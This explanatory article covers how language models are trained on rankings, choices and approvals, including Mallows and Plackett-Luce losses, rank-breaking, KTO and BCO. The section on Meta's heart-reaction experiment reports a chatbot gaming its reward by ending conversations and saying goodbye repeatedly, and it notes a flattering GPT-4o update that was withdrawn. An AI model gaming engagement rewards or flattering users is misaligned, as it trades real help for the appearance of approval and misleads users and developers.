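Under Mallows-RMJ with $\phi = 0.5$ and a central ranking of A, B, C, D, annotators pick A 53% of the time, B 27%, C 13% and D 7%. Raising A's score from 2 to 6 changes none of these numbers, because A was already first. Under multinomial logit, the same change would raise A's share from 64% to 99%. When annotators compare only two responses, they pick the better one 67% of the time under Mallows-RMJ, whether the pair is A and B or A and D. The model therefore fits an annotator who makes mistakes at a fixed rate, like the one in the previous section who misclicks on one comparison in ten.

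Tang and Feng suggest that relying on order makes the model robust to noisy feedback, which might explain why its top-2 version came out ahead on most of their benchmarks. The top-k formula is more convincing as a source of training losses than as a description of how annotators think, which is hard to believe. If the same annotator puts B first by mistake, Plackett-Luce gives A an 84% chance of coming second. Mallows-RMJ gives A only 14%, less than the 29% it gives D, the response that ruins the shirt.

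To turn it into a loss, write $g_y = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$ for the score that the policy implies for response $y$. For the list "A then B" out of four, the model charges three points if the policy ranks B above A, one point if it ranks C above B, and one if it ranks D above B. A count like this is useless for gradient training, because a small change in the policy almost never alters it. Tang and Feng therefore replace each yes-or-no test with a smooth logistic curve:

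$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \phi(x) \, \big[\, 3\,\sigma(g_B - g_A) + \sigma(g_C - g_B) + \sigma(g_D - g_B) \,\big]$$

Because of the smoothing, the loss keeps falling as A moves further above B, even though the original model depends only on which of them is higher. The loss also does not directly compare A with C or D. It relies on A being above B and B being above the others.

Three factors determine how strongly each part of an answer changes the policy.

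The first is $-\log \phi(x)$, which gives more weight to prompts with low dispersion. A prompt with $\phi = 0.1$ counts 3.3 times as much as one with $\phi = 0.5$. Most prompts have only one annotator, so $\phi$ can't be estimated from how often annotators disagree. Tang and Feng instead use a proxy from earlier work, the entropy of the language model's predictions for the next piece of text. If the model's wording is highly predictable, the prompt counts as low-dispersion. This proxy seems unreliable, because a model might refuse a request in very predictable words even when people disagree strongly about whether it should refuse.

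The weight of each comparison also depends on its position in the list. The comparison between first and second place has a weight of $K - 1$, the one between second and third has $K - 2$, and so on, while each comparison between the last reported response and an unreported one has a weight of 1. For a top-3 list out of five, the weights are 4, 3, 1 and 1. Mistakes at the top of the ranking therefore carry the largest penalty, which suits a policy meant mainly to produce the best response.

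The last factor measures how close the two implied scores are. For a gap of $g$, it equals $\sigma(g)(1 - \sigma(g))$, which peaks at 0.25 when the scores are equal and shrinks as they separate in either direction. Suppose the policy's implied score for C is 4 points above its score for B, and an annotator says B is better. DPO gives the correction a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, while the Mallows loss gives it 0.02. The small weight is right if the annotator misclicked, but it also means the Mallows loss will barely correct the policy when the policy is wrong. This matters less early in training, since the implied scores all start out equal.

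### Splitting a list into pairs

Developers who already have software for training on pairs can convert a list into pairs instead. If someone picks A first and B second from options A, B, C and D, that implies five comparisons, one for every pair except C and D. The standard pairwise loss treats these as five separate judgements.

Like the pairs from InstructGPT's rankings, these pairs aren't independent. Six independent comparisons between four responses could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are rankings. The rest contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities for the full ranking A, B, C, D gives 0.29, whereas Plackett-Luce gives 0.31. The product is lower because treating the pairs as independent gives some probability to cycles.

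Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that, for full rankings, this mistake doesn't damage the learned scores in the long run. They assumed that annotators follow Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with unknown weights. Under these assumptions, estimates from both the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and the all-pairs method used for InstructGPT converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rankings.

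The full likelihood is more efficient, however, meaning that with enough rankings its estimates vary less around the truth. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both methods' errors fell as the number of rankings grew, but the full likelihood's error was smaller, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per ranking than with four. The researchers' guaranteed bound for the full likelihood looks worse, because it contains a factor that grows with $K$, but they attribute this to a loose proof. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, also found that full and simplified likelihood methods each converge as the number of compared items grows, with a trade-off between efficiency and computation.

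These results assume a fixed set of features, whereas a real reward model learns its own. Splitting lists into pairs can also slow training. In Tang and Feng's runs, DPO on all the pairs implied by top-2 lists took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for training on the lists directly. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should save much of the extra time.

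Even an estimator that converges can lead to a bad policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four options in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated score falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. This happens because options that rarely appear in the comparisons can get scores that are too high by chance. They propose judging each policy by the low end of the plausible range for its reward, which favors policies that avoid options with little data. They argue that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect in practice. Richer feedback doesn't remove this problem, because a ranking provides no evidence about responses the annotator never saw.

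### Which pairs give correct scores

Researchers call converting rankings into pairs "rank-breaking", and they worked out much of its theory before anyone applied it to language models. A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true scores as the data grows. Whether rank-breaking is consistent depends on which pairs the developer keeps.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that using every pair in a full ranking is consistent under Plackett-Luce. Using every pair that includes at least one of the top $k$ responses is also consistent. For $k = 2$ and $K = 4$, these are the five pairs above. Using only neighbours in the ranking (first against second, second against third, and so on) is inconsistent unless all the responses are equally good.

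The reason is clearest in a best-of-4 choice, which splits into three pairs, with the winner beating each of the others. Only choices won by A or B produce a pair between the two. If A wins 64% of the time and B 24%, A wins 73% of those pairs, which is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. A top-k list is a series of such choices, so the same reasoning applies at each position, but it fails when the decision to keep a pair depends on where the loser ended up.

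The table shows what would happen with unlimited data from annotators who follow Plackett-Luce with the scores above. The true gap between A and B is 1.

| Pairs the developer keeps | Share that A wins against B | Score gap this implies |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from a full ranking | 73% | 1.0 |
| All five pairs from a top-2 list | 73% | 1.0 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 69% | 0.8 |
| Reported against unreported, from an unordered top-2 set | 82% | 1.5 |
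| First against last only | 93% | 2.6 |

Keeping only pairs of neighbours understates the gap between A and B because it discards the rankings in which another response comes between them, and A ranks above B in 85% of those. Keeping only the pair of first and last overstates the gap.

The last row matters because pairing the best response with the worst is common. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and keep only the top and bottom ones. If the rankings came from noisy annotators, this would exaggerate the gaps between responses by different factors. The gap between A and B would grow from 1 to 2.6, and the gap between A and D from 3 to 5.6. A developer couldn't correct this by adjusting $\beta$, which rescales every gap by the same factor. This argument doesn't directly apply to rankings based on a reward model's fixed scores, because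 those rankings aren't random draws from Plackett-Luce.

Khetan and Oh use separators to explain which pairs from an incomplete ranking are safe to use. A separator is a response that has a known order relative to every other response and at least one response below it. In "A then B", both A and B are separators, so the developer can use the pairs between each of them and every response below it. All the pairs belonging to one separator must have equal weight, so a developer who keeps "A over B" and "A over C" but drops "A over D" for being too easy loses the guarantee. Different separators can have different weights, and Khetan and Oh work out which weights give the best accuracy.

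An unordered top-2 set has no separators, because the order of A and B is unknown. It implies four comparisons, but none can safely be used as an ordinary pair. The consistent option is to keep the set whole and use the summed probability described earlier. Khetan and Oh prove that this gives correct scores in the long run.

In their simulations, using every implied pair produced errors that never disappeared, but it also made the estimates less variable. With little data, the lower variability can outweigh the bias. Consistency therefore matters more to a company with a million rankings than to a small project with a few thousand.

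### Are larger choice sets really more informative?

Under Plackett-Luce, a larger choice set gives more evidence per question. Comparisons with no response in common are independent in this model, so in a ranking of A, B, C and D, whether A beats B has no bearing on whether C beats D. One ranking of $K$ responses therefore contains about $K/2$ independent comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to prove that doubling $K$ roughly halves the number of questions needed, up to a limit.

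Wang and colleagues' method even fills the choice set with copies of the same two responses to get several independent comparisons at once. They warn that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", since a person is unlikely to judge each copy afresh. Suppose the choice set contains two copies of A and two of B. The Plackett-Luce (PL) model treats the two A-against-B comparisons as independent, so it predicts they will disagree 39% of the time. An annotator who has read both responses would rank identical copies next to each other.

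Real choice sets have a milder version of this problem. The model assumes that a person's errors on different responses are independent, but they often have a common cause. An annotator who wrongly believes that hydrogen peroxide ruins white cotton will mark down every response that recommends it. If three of the nine responses in a set do so, the ranking will seem to contain several pieces of evidence against peroxide, though all of them come from one mistaken belief. Asking three people to rank three responses each would give the developer a chance to notice the mistake.

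## How is a system trained on approvals?

To learn from approvals, a developer needs a model of the annotator's hidden threshold. In the usual one, a person approves a response when its utility plus some random noise exceeds that threshold. Suppose everyone shares the same scores $r(x, y)$, but each person $j$ has a threshold $t_j$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, then

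$$P(j \text{ approves } y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - t_j\big)$$

Training on approvals uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with person $j$'s approval threshold $t_j$ in place of the second response's score. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y) - t_j)$ if the person approved and $-\log \sigma(t_j - r(x, y))$ if they didn't. Most systems leave out $t_j$, which treats everyone's threshold as zero. Training the reward model then becomes ordinary yes-or-no classification, and a score of zero means that half of people would approve.

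### Lenient and strict annotators

Leaving out the thresholds can reverse the learned order of two responses. The table shows how often two annotators would approve each response about the shirt, using the scores from the previous section.

| Response | Score | Lenient annotator (threshold −1) | Strict annotator (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 95% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 0 | 73% | 12% |
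| D | −1 | 50% | 5% |

Both annotators approve A most often and D least often. But suppose the strict one judges only A and the lenient one judges only C. The approval rates in the data are then 50% for A and 73% for C, so a reward model with a single threshold gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 1. It ranks pouring white wine on the stain (C) above the thorough recipe (A), and more data of the same kind will only make this wrong ranking more certain.

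Assigning responses to annotators at random corrects the order. If both annotators judge everything, A gets 73% approval and C gets 43%, and approval voting picks a winner by ranking these shares. But the learned gap between A and C is about 1.3 instead of the true 2, because averaging over annotators with different thresholds pulls the approval rates towards 50%.

A developer can do better by comparing marks that one person gave to two responses to the same prompt. Take only the cases where the person approved one response and rejected the other. The odds that A was the approved one are

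$$\frac{P(\text{A yes, C no})}{P(\text{A no, C yes})} = \frac{e^{r_A - t_j}}{e^{r_C - t_j}} = e^{r_A - r_C}$$

The threshold cancels when we consider only cases where an annotator gives A and C different marks. Each annotator favours A in 88% of these cases, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 2, provided the noise in the two marks is independent. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) uses a similar cancellation for noise-free quality labels with an unknown threshold. This method discards pairs with matching marks, and the lenient annotator gives A and C the same mark 71% of the time.

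Estimating a threshold for each person keeps all the marks, but it only works if people's judgements overlap. If the strict annotator has judged only A, and no one else has judged it, raising both A's score and that annotator's threshold by 1 changes none of the predicted approval rates, so no amount of such data can separate the two. In a chat product, users mostly judge answers to their own questions, and many leave only a mark or two. Any overlap has to come from the reward model treating similar responses alike.

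A developer who recruits annotators can choose which responses to ask them about. Villemaud and colleagues designed a procedure, similar to a binary search, that uses a person's earlier marks to narrow down their threshold and then asks about responses near it, where their marks are most informative. The procedure still needs some annotators with thresholds in the right range, because even a hundred strict annotators would reject every response in a mediocre group.

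### Training the policy on single marks

Skipping the reward model is harder with approvals than with pairs. The DPO substitution replaces the score with $g_y + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $g_y$ is again the policy's implied score, $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$. With a single response, neither $Z(x)$ nor the threshold cancels. The two best-known methods replace these unknown terms with an estimate called the reference point and differ mainly in how they choose it.

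Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced the older of the two. The full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The KTO loss on each example is

$$\text{approved: } \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(g_y - \beta z_0)\big] \qquad \text{disapproved: } \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta z_0 - g_y)\big]$$

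Here $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights for desirable and undesirable examples. In DPO, the rejected response acts as the reference point. KTO instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of $\log \rho_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. An approved response therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than that of a typical response.

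Sampling new responses to calculate $z_0$ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the current batch of training examples. It pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, so a question about wine stains might be paired with advice on tax returns. It then averages $\log \rho_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people often selected them for being especially good or bad, which makes them unrepresentative.

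The paper explains the method's success by arguing that the model can't make progress by crudely raising the probability of approved text, because $z_0$ would rise too. This argument seems too strong. Training treats $z_0$ as a fixed number at each step, so it never directly pushes the model to keep $z_0$ low. The value of $z_0$ only affects the size of each update.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of approvals and disapprovals. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training generally works best when the total weight of the approved examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the disapproved ones. With one approval for every ten disapprovals, this means setting $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the disapproved examples more total weight for tasks where avoiding bad responses matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

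They also prove that DPO can favour the response that fewer people prefer if the majority is narrow and the reference policy produces the minority's choice much more often. This is the effect that kept B ahead of A in the first section, and a smaller $\beta$ removes it. A single KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other response, but this result doesn't show which response is more likely at the end of training.

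KTO matched or beat DPO in its inventors' own tests, and others have since adapted it. For example, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models.

### From classification to DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the ordinary classification loss and prove a link to DPO. If $g_w$ is the implied score of an approved response and $g_l$ that of a disapproved response to the same prompt, then

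$$-\log \sigma(g_w - g_l) \; < \; -\log \sigma(g_w) - \log \sigma(-g_l)$$

The DPO loss is always smaller than the classification loss on the two marks. The DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(g_w - g_l)})$, and the classification loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(g_w - g_l)} + e^{-g_w} + e^{g_l})$, which has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm. Reducing the classification loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

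The classification loss is a useful ceiling on the DPO loss only if the two are close. Suppose the implied scores are 5 for the approved response and 4 for the disapproved one. The DPO loss is 0.31, because the approved response scores higher, but the classification loss is 4.02, nearly all of it because the disapproved response scores far above zero. Jung and colleagues fix this by subtracting a reference point $\delta$ from both scores. The best choice is the midpoint, here 4.5, which lowers the classification loss to 0.95. In practice they set $\delta$ halfway between the average implied score of all approved examples and that of all disapproved ones, and update it during training. In their experiments with paired data, plain classification did worse than DPO, and adding the shift closed most or all of the gap.

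The inequality also assumes that approved and disapproved responses come from the same mix of prompts, which is unlikely in a real product. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-ups will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-downs mostly from coding prompts, so a classifier could learn to tell the topics apart instead of the good and bad answers. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) therefore trains a small extra model to predict whether a prompt came from the thumbs-up data, and uses the odds as a weight:

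$$\text{approved: } -\log \sigma(g_y - \delta) \qquad \text{disapproved: } -w(x) \log \sigma(\delta - g_y), \quad w(x) = \frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)}$$

A thumbs-down has a weight of 9 on a writing prompt with a 90% chance of coming from the thumbs-up data, and a weight of 0.25 on a coding prompt with a 20% chance. With these weights, the few thumbs-down ratings on writing balance the many thumbs-up ratings.

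KTO and BCO treat surprising marks differently. When someone approves a response whose implied score is far below the reference point, BCO makes a large correction, as DPO would for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order. KTO makes almost none, because its loss flattens out at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can therefore ignore hard but correct examples along with mislabelled ones, which is the same trade-off as with the Mallows loss.

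Neither method considers who gave a mark. Both $z_0$ and $\delta$ are shared across users, so a strict user's thumbs-down counts the same as a lenient user's. BCO's weights correct for differences between prompts, which helps only if strict and lenient users ask about different things.

### Approvals for one person

To suit one person, a system can learn from how that person's writing differs from other people's. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats text that the target user wrote as approved and text that other users wrote as disapproved, so nobody has to rate anything. But most of what other people write is perfectly acceptable to the target user too, and penalising it would teach the model to avoid clear sentences and correct facts as well as other people's habits.

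Their method, C-BPO, subtracts an estimate of this overlap:

$$\mathcal{L} = L^+_{\text{user}} + \frac{1}{1 - \alpha} \max\big\{0, \; L^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha L^-_{\text{user}}\big\}$$

$L^+$ is the average loss from treating a set of texts as approved, and $L^-$ is the average loss from treating it as disapproved. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the share of other people's text that would also suit the target user. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 40% of the others' text resembles the user's own, so subtracting 0.4 times the loss on the user's text leaves an estimate of the loss from the 60% that differs. This estimate can become negative when a flexible model overfits, so the formula takes the maximum of the estimate and zero.

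Ma and colleagues tested this on five writing tasks, such as headlines and reviews, measuring how many words the output shared with what the user had written. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO and BCO scored below plain fine-tuning on the user's own text in all five tasks, while C-BPO scored above it in all five. For review writing, the scores were 0.298 for KTO, 0.315 for BCO, 0.319 for plain fine-tuning and 0.353 for C-BPO. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether someone would like a response. C-BPO also needs access to other users' raw text, which raises privacy problems.

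### Who clicks the buttons?

Recruited annotators judge whatever a developer gives them, but users of a chat product choose whether to give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers. The 372 users left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, who reported giving feedback more often. Of these, 400 said they had used the feedback buttons, and 29% of those 400 said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. But the survey asked about occasions of use, not single messages, and people who answer surveys may be unusually willing to give feedback.

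People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are probably reacting to something unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses feedback that Claude users chose to submit, warns that such data may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic conversations. The threshold model can account for this by giving each person two thresholds. The person clicks thumbs-up on responses above the high threshold and thumbs-down on responses below the low one. Most responses fall between the two and get no mark.

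If unhappy users click more readily than happy ones, the approval rate also understates quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where only 34% of marks were positive but the corrected estimate of the share of satisfactory responses was 83%. A gap that large would arise if people were about nine times as likely to leave a mark after a bad response as after a good one.

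Morandi and Viswanathan's correction sorts conversations into topics, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by how often they occur. They tested it on simulated feedback, where they knew the true quality. The corrected estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. The correction worked only when they supplied rough estimates of how often people click and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. Without these, many combinations of quality and clicking habits fit the same counts equally well, and the corrected estimates were off by 22 to 33 points.

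### Meta's test with heart reactions

The most detailed public account of training a chatbot on users' marks is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team used the Love Reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can add by pressing and holding a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose it partly because it was correlated with users returning. On a user's first day, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. The correlation may exist because people who already like a chatbot both send hearts and return.

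The researchers trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. The training set had a million conversations, and they raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough of them to learn from. They treated all the others as negative examples, although most users had simply not reacted. On later, unseen conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

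They also checked whether a model trained on marks given to single responses can rank two responses to the same prompt, since a user might click the heart in reaction to the topic or an earlier part of the conversation. They took Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because each label came from a direct comparison between two responses, and the response to keep was picked at random. Real marks also depend on users' thresholds and on when they decide to click.

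P[Love] predicted users' behaviour well across versions of the chatbot. For ten earlier versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from real users.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

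| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent when many came from the same users.

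The "bye" column shows how the policy exploited the reward. People often add a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained models became more cheerful and ended conversations sooner, asking about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the model answered a user's greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

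P[Love] also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues conclude that the signal mainly improves tone. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering. The update's training had included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

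### Learning what is acceptable from examples

A heart shows that a response was acceptable, but the lack of a heart doesn't show much about the others. A developer might therefore train only on the approved responses. Fine-tuning on example answers works the same way. Each prompt has a set of acceptable responses, the system has to produce only one of them, and each training example shows one.

A system can fit such data perfectly and still be bad. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* with only two possible rules. For laundry, one rule might be that only cold-water methods are acceptable, and the other that both cold and hot methods are. If the strict rule is true, every approved example uses cold water, but those examples also fit the looser rule. A learner that settles on the looser rule can recommend hot water for every new stain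 without contradicting its training data. In ordinary classification, each example has one right answer, so seeing "cold" would rule out "hot".

One natural remedy is to choose the smallest set that fits the examples. If hot and cold methods were equally common among acceptable answers, ten examples would all use cold water only about one time in a thousand, so a rule that allows only cold water is the better guess. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* that this approach works when the examples are a uniform random sample of the acceptable items and the family of possible sets isn't too complex.

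The smallest-set approach can fail when the people giving examples habitually choose the same responses. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 responses to a prompt and a rival rule accepts ten, with only one response in common, and everybody demonstrates that one. The approach picks the rival rule because it accepts fewer responses. If the system then chooses among those ten responses with equal probability, it is wrong 90% of the time. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail in the same way, even with unlimited data, if it is based on the assumption that people choose among acceptable responses with equal probability.

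An alternative is to look for a response that many plausible rules accept, without deciding which rule is true. Every rule starts with the same weight, and the learner gives the response whose accepting rules have the most total weight. After seeing an acceptable response, the learner discards the rules that reject it and doubles the weight of any remaining rule that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

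The total weight never increases, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the answer it was shown, but the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. The learner can therefore make at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is about 20 for a million rules. This limit holds no matter how many responses are acceptable. However, it assumes that the true rule is on the list, and tracking every rule would be impractical for a large language model.

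Learning is harder if the learner considers only rules that name a single response per prompt. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partial Feedback Online Learning* that seeing one acceptable response then doesn't rule out any individual rule, since the response that rule names might be acceptable too. So they track groups of rules that could jointly explain the examples. They prove that without the assumption that some fixed group of rules generates all the acceptable responses, a learner can keep making avoidable mistakes at a constant rate, even with only two rules.

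A yes-or-no mark on the learner's own response can resolve doubts that examples leave open. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with three possible answers, which could be "take it to a dry cleaner", "wash it cold" and "wash it warm". Under one kind of rule, the dry cleaner is always acceptable, and so is either cold or warm washing, depending on the garment. Under the other, both kinds of washing are always acceptable and the dry cleaner never is. A single mark on "take it to a dry cleaner" shows which kind of rule is true, and the learner can then give one answer that is right for every garment. If people only demonstrate washing, their examples can't show which kind is true, and no answer is certain to be acceptable for a new garment.

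Examples can also be much less efficient than yes-or-no marks. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if prompts have up to three acceptable responses, halving the error rate can take about eight times as many examples in the worst case, even in problems where about twice as many yes-or-no marks would be enough. Their guarantee for yes-or-no marks gets weaker as the number of possible responses grows, because a learner that proposes responses at random rarely tests the one that matters. Free text has an enormous number of possible responses. But a deployed chatbot doesn't propose responses at random, so a thumbs-down usually rules out something that users would otherwise keep seeing.

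## Which formats work better in experiments?

The most direct comparison of choice formats on language models is Tang and Feng's test of RCPO, though no people took part in it. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to generate five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ranked the five with a reward model called Skywork. From each ranking, they kept only what each format needed: the best response for a best-of-5 choice, the first two for a top-2 list, and the best and worst for a pair.

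Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each trained model's answers with a fixed set of rival answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 varied questions, Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and the UltraFeedback test uses prompts that resemble the training data. "Logit" is the loss built on Plackett-Luce, and it is the same as DPO for a single pair.

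| Training data | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| Yes-or-no labels | KTO | 29.7 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 53.3 |
| Best-worst pair | Logit (DPO) | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| All pairs implied by top-2 list | Logit (DPO) | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Best-of-5 choice | Logit | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
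| Top-2 list | Logit | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Best-worst pair | Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Best-of-5 choice | Mallows | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Top-2 list | Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Whether it helps to collect a second choice depends on the loss. With the Mallows loss, top-2 lists beat best-of-5 choices on all four measures, by one to three points. With the logit loss, top-2 lists did slightly worse on three of the four. The standard error is about 1.7 points on the unadjusted AlpacaEval figures and 1 point on the UltraFeedback test, so several of these gaps could be due to chance.

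The loss mattered at least as much as the format. Replacing DPO with the Mallows loss on the same pairs added 8.5 points on AlpacaEval, and then moving from pairs to top-2 lists added 4.3 more. The Mallows loss with only pairs also scored higher than the logit loss with top-2 lists on three of the four measures. A developer who already has a large set of pairs might gain more by changing the loss than by collecting longer lists.

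### How solid are the gains?

Much of the improvement on AlpacaEval disappears after an adjustment for answer length. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and the adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Mallows with top-2 lists leads DPO by 12.8 points before the adjustment and by 0.7 after. SimPO had the best adjusted score, 44.2. It is a variant of DPO that trains on pairs and corrects for length in its loss.

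Results on other models were mixed. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, Mallows with top-2 lists beat DPO by 3.7 points before the adjustment but lost by 2.4 after it. With Mistral-7B, the same method beat DPO by 6.3 points even after the adjustment. The choice of judge also mattered. When Tang and Feng had GPT-5-mini judge the Llama models on Arena-Hard, Mallows with top-2 lists scored 25.8, DPO scored 25.9, and Mallows with pairs scored 27.4.

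Reporting more than two places brought little. With five responses and the Mallows loss, the results were:

| Places reported | AlpacaEval 2 | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 (full ranking) | 51.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Only the Arena-Hard score improved when rankings went beyond two places, and the gain was smaller than its margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order, so longer lists add noise. This is plausible for human rankers, and a reward model may also be unreliable at judging which of two mediocre responses is worse. The Mallows loss could be another cause, because for a full ranking it compares each response only with its neighbours and so never compares the best response directly with the worst.

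Tang and Feng also found that Mallows with top-2 lists needed only about 40% of the training data to match DPO trained on all of it. But each Mallows example contains five responses and each DPO example contains two, so Mallows used fewer prompts but about as many responses. DPO's pairs came from rankings of five responses, so the experiment can't show how top-2 lists compare with the usual pairwise feedback, where the annotator sees only two.

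DPO scored 8 points higher on the length-adjusted measure when trained on only the best-worst pair than when trained on all the implied pairs, although the theory of rank-breaking favours keeping them all. That theory doesn't directly apply here, because the rankings came from a reward model's fixed scores. The best-worst pair is also the one that the reward model is least likely to have in the wrong order. In addition, the same response appears in several of the implied pairs, and this kind of repetition caused OpenAI's reward model to overfit. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

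KTO scored 7 to 11 points below DPO, but this is weak evidence about training on real approvals, because the labels came from a ranking and nobody had said which responses were acceptable.

### Do ratings and choices agree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings put responses in the same order as direct choices. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen annotators rated 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same responses in 500 pairs and, for each pair, picked the better response or marked the two equal. The researchers pooled three people's answers for each item and converted the ratings into an order, so if one response got a 5 and the other a 4, the first counted as the winner. They repeated the comparison with ratings and choices from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, for 42,000 pairs.

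| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

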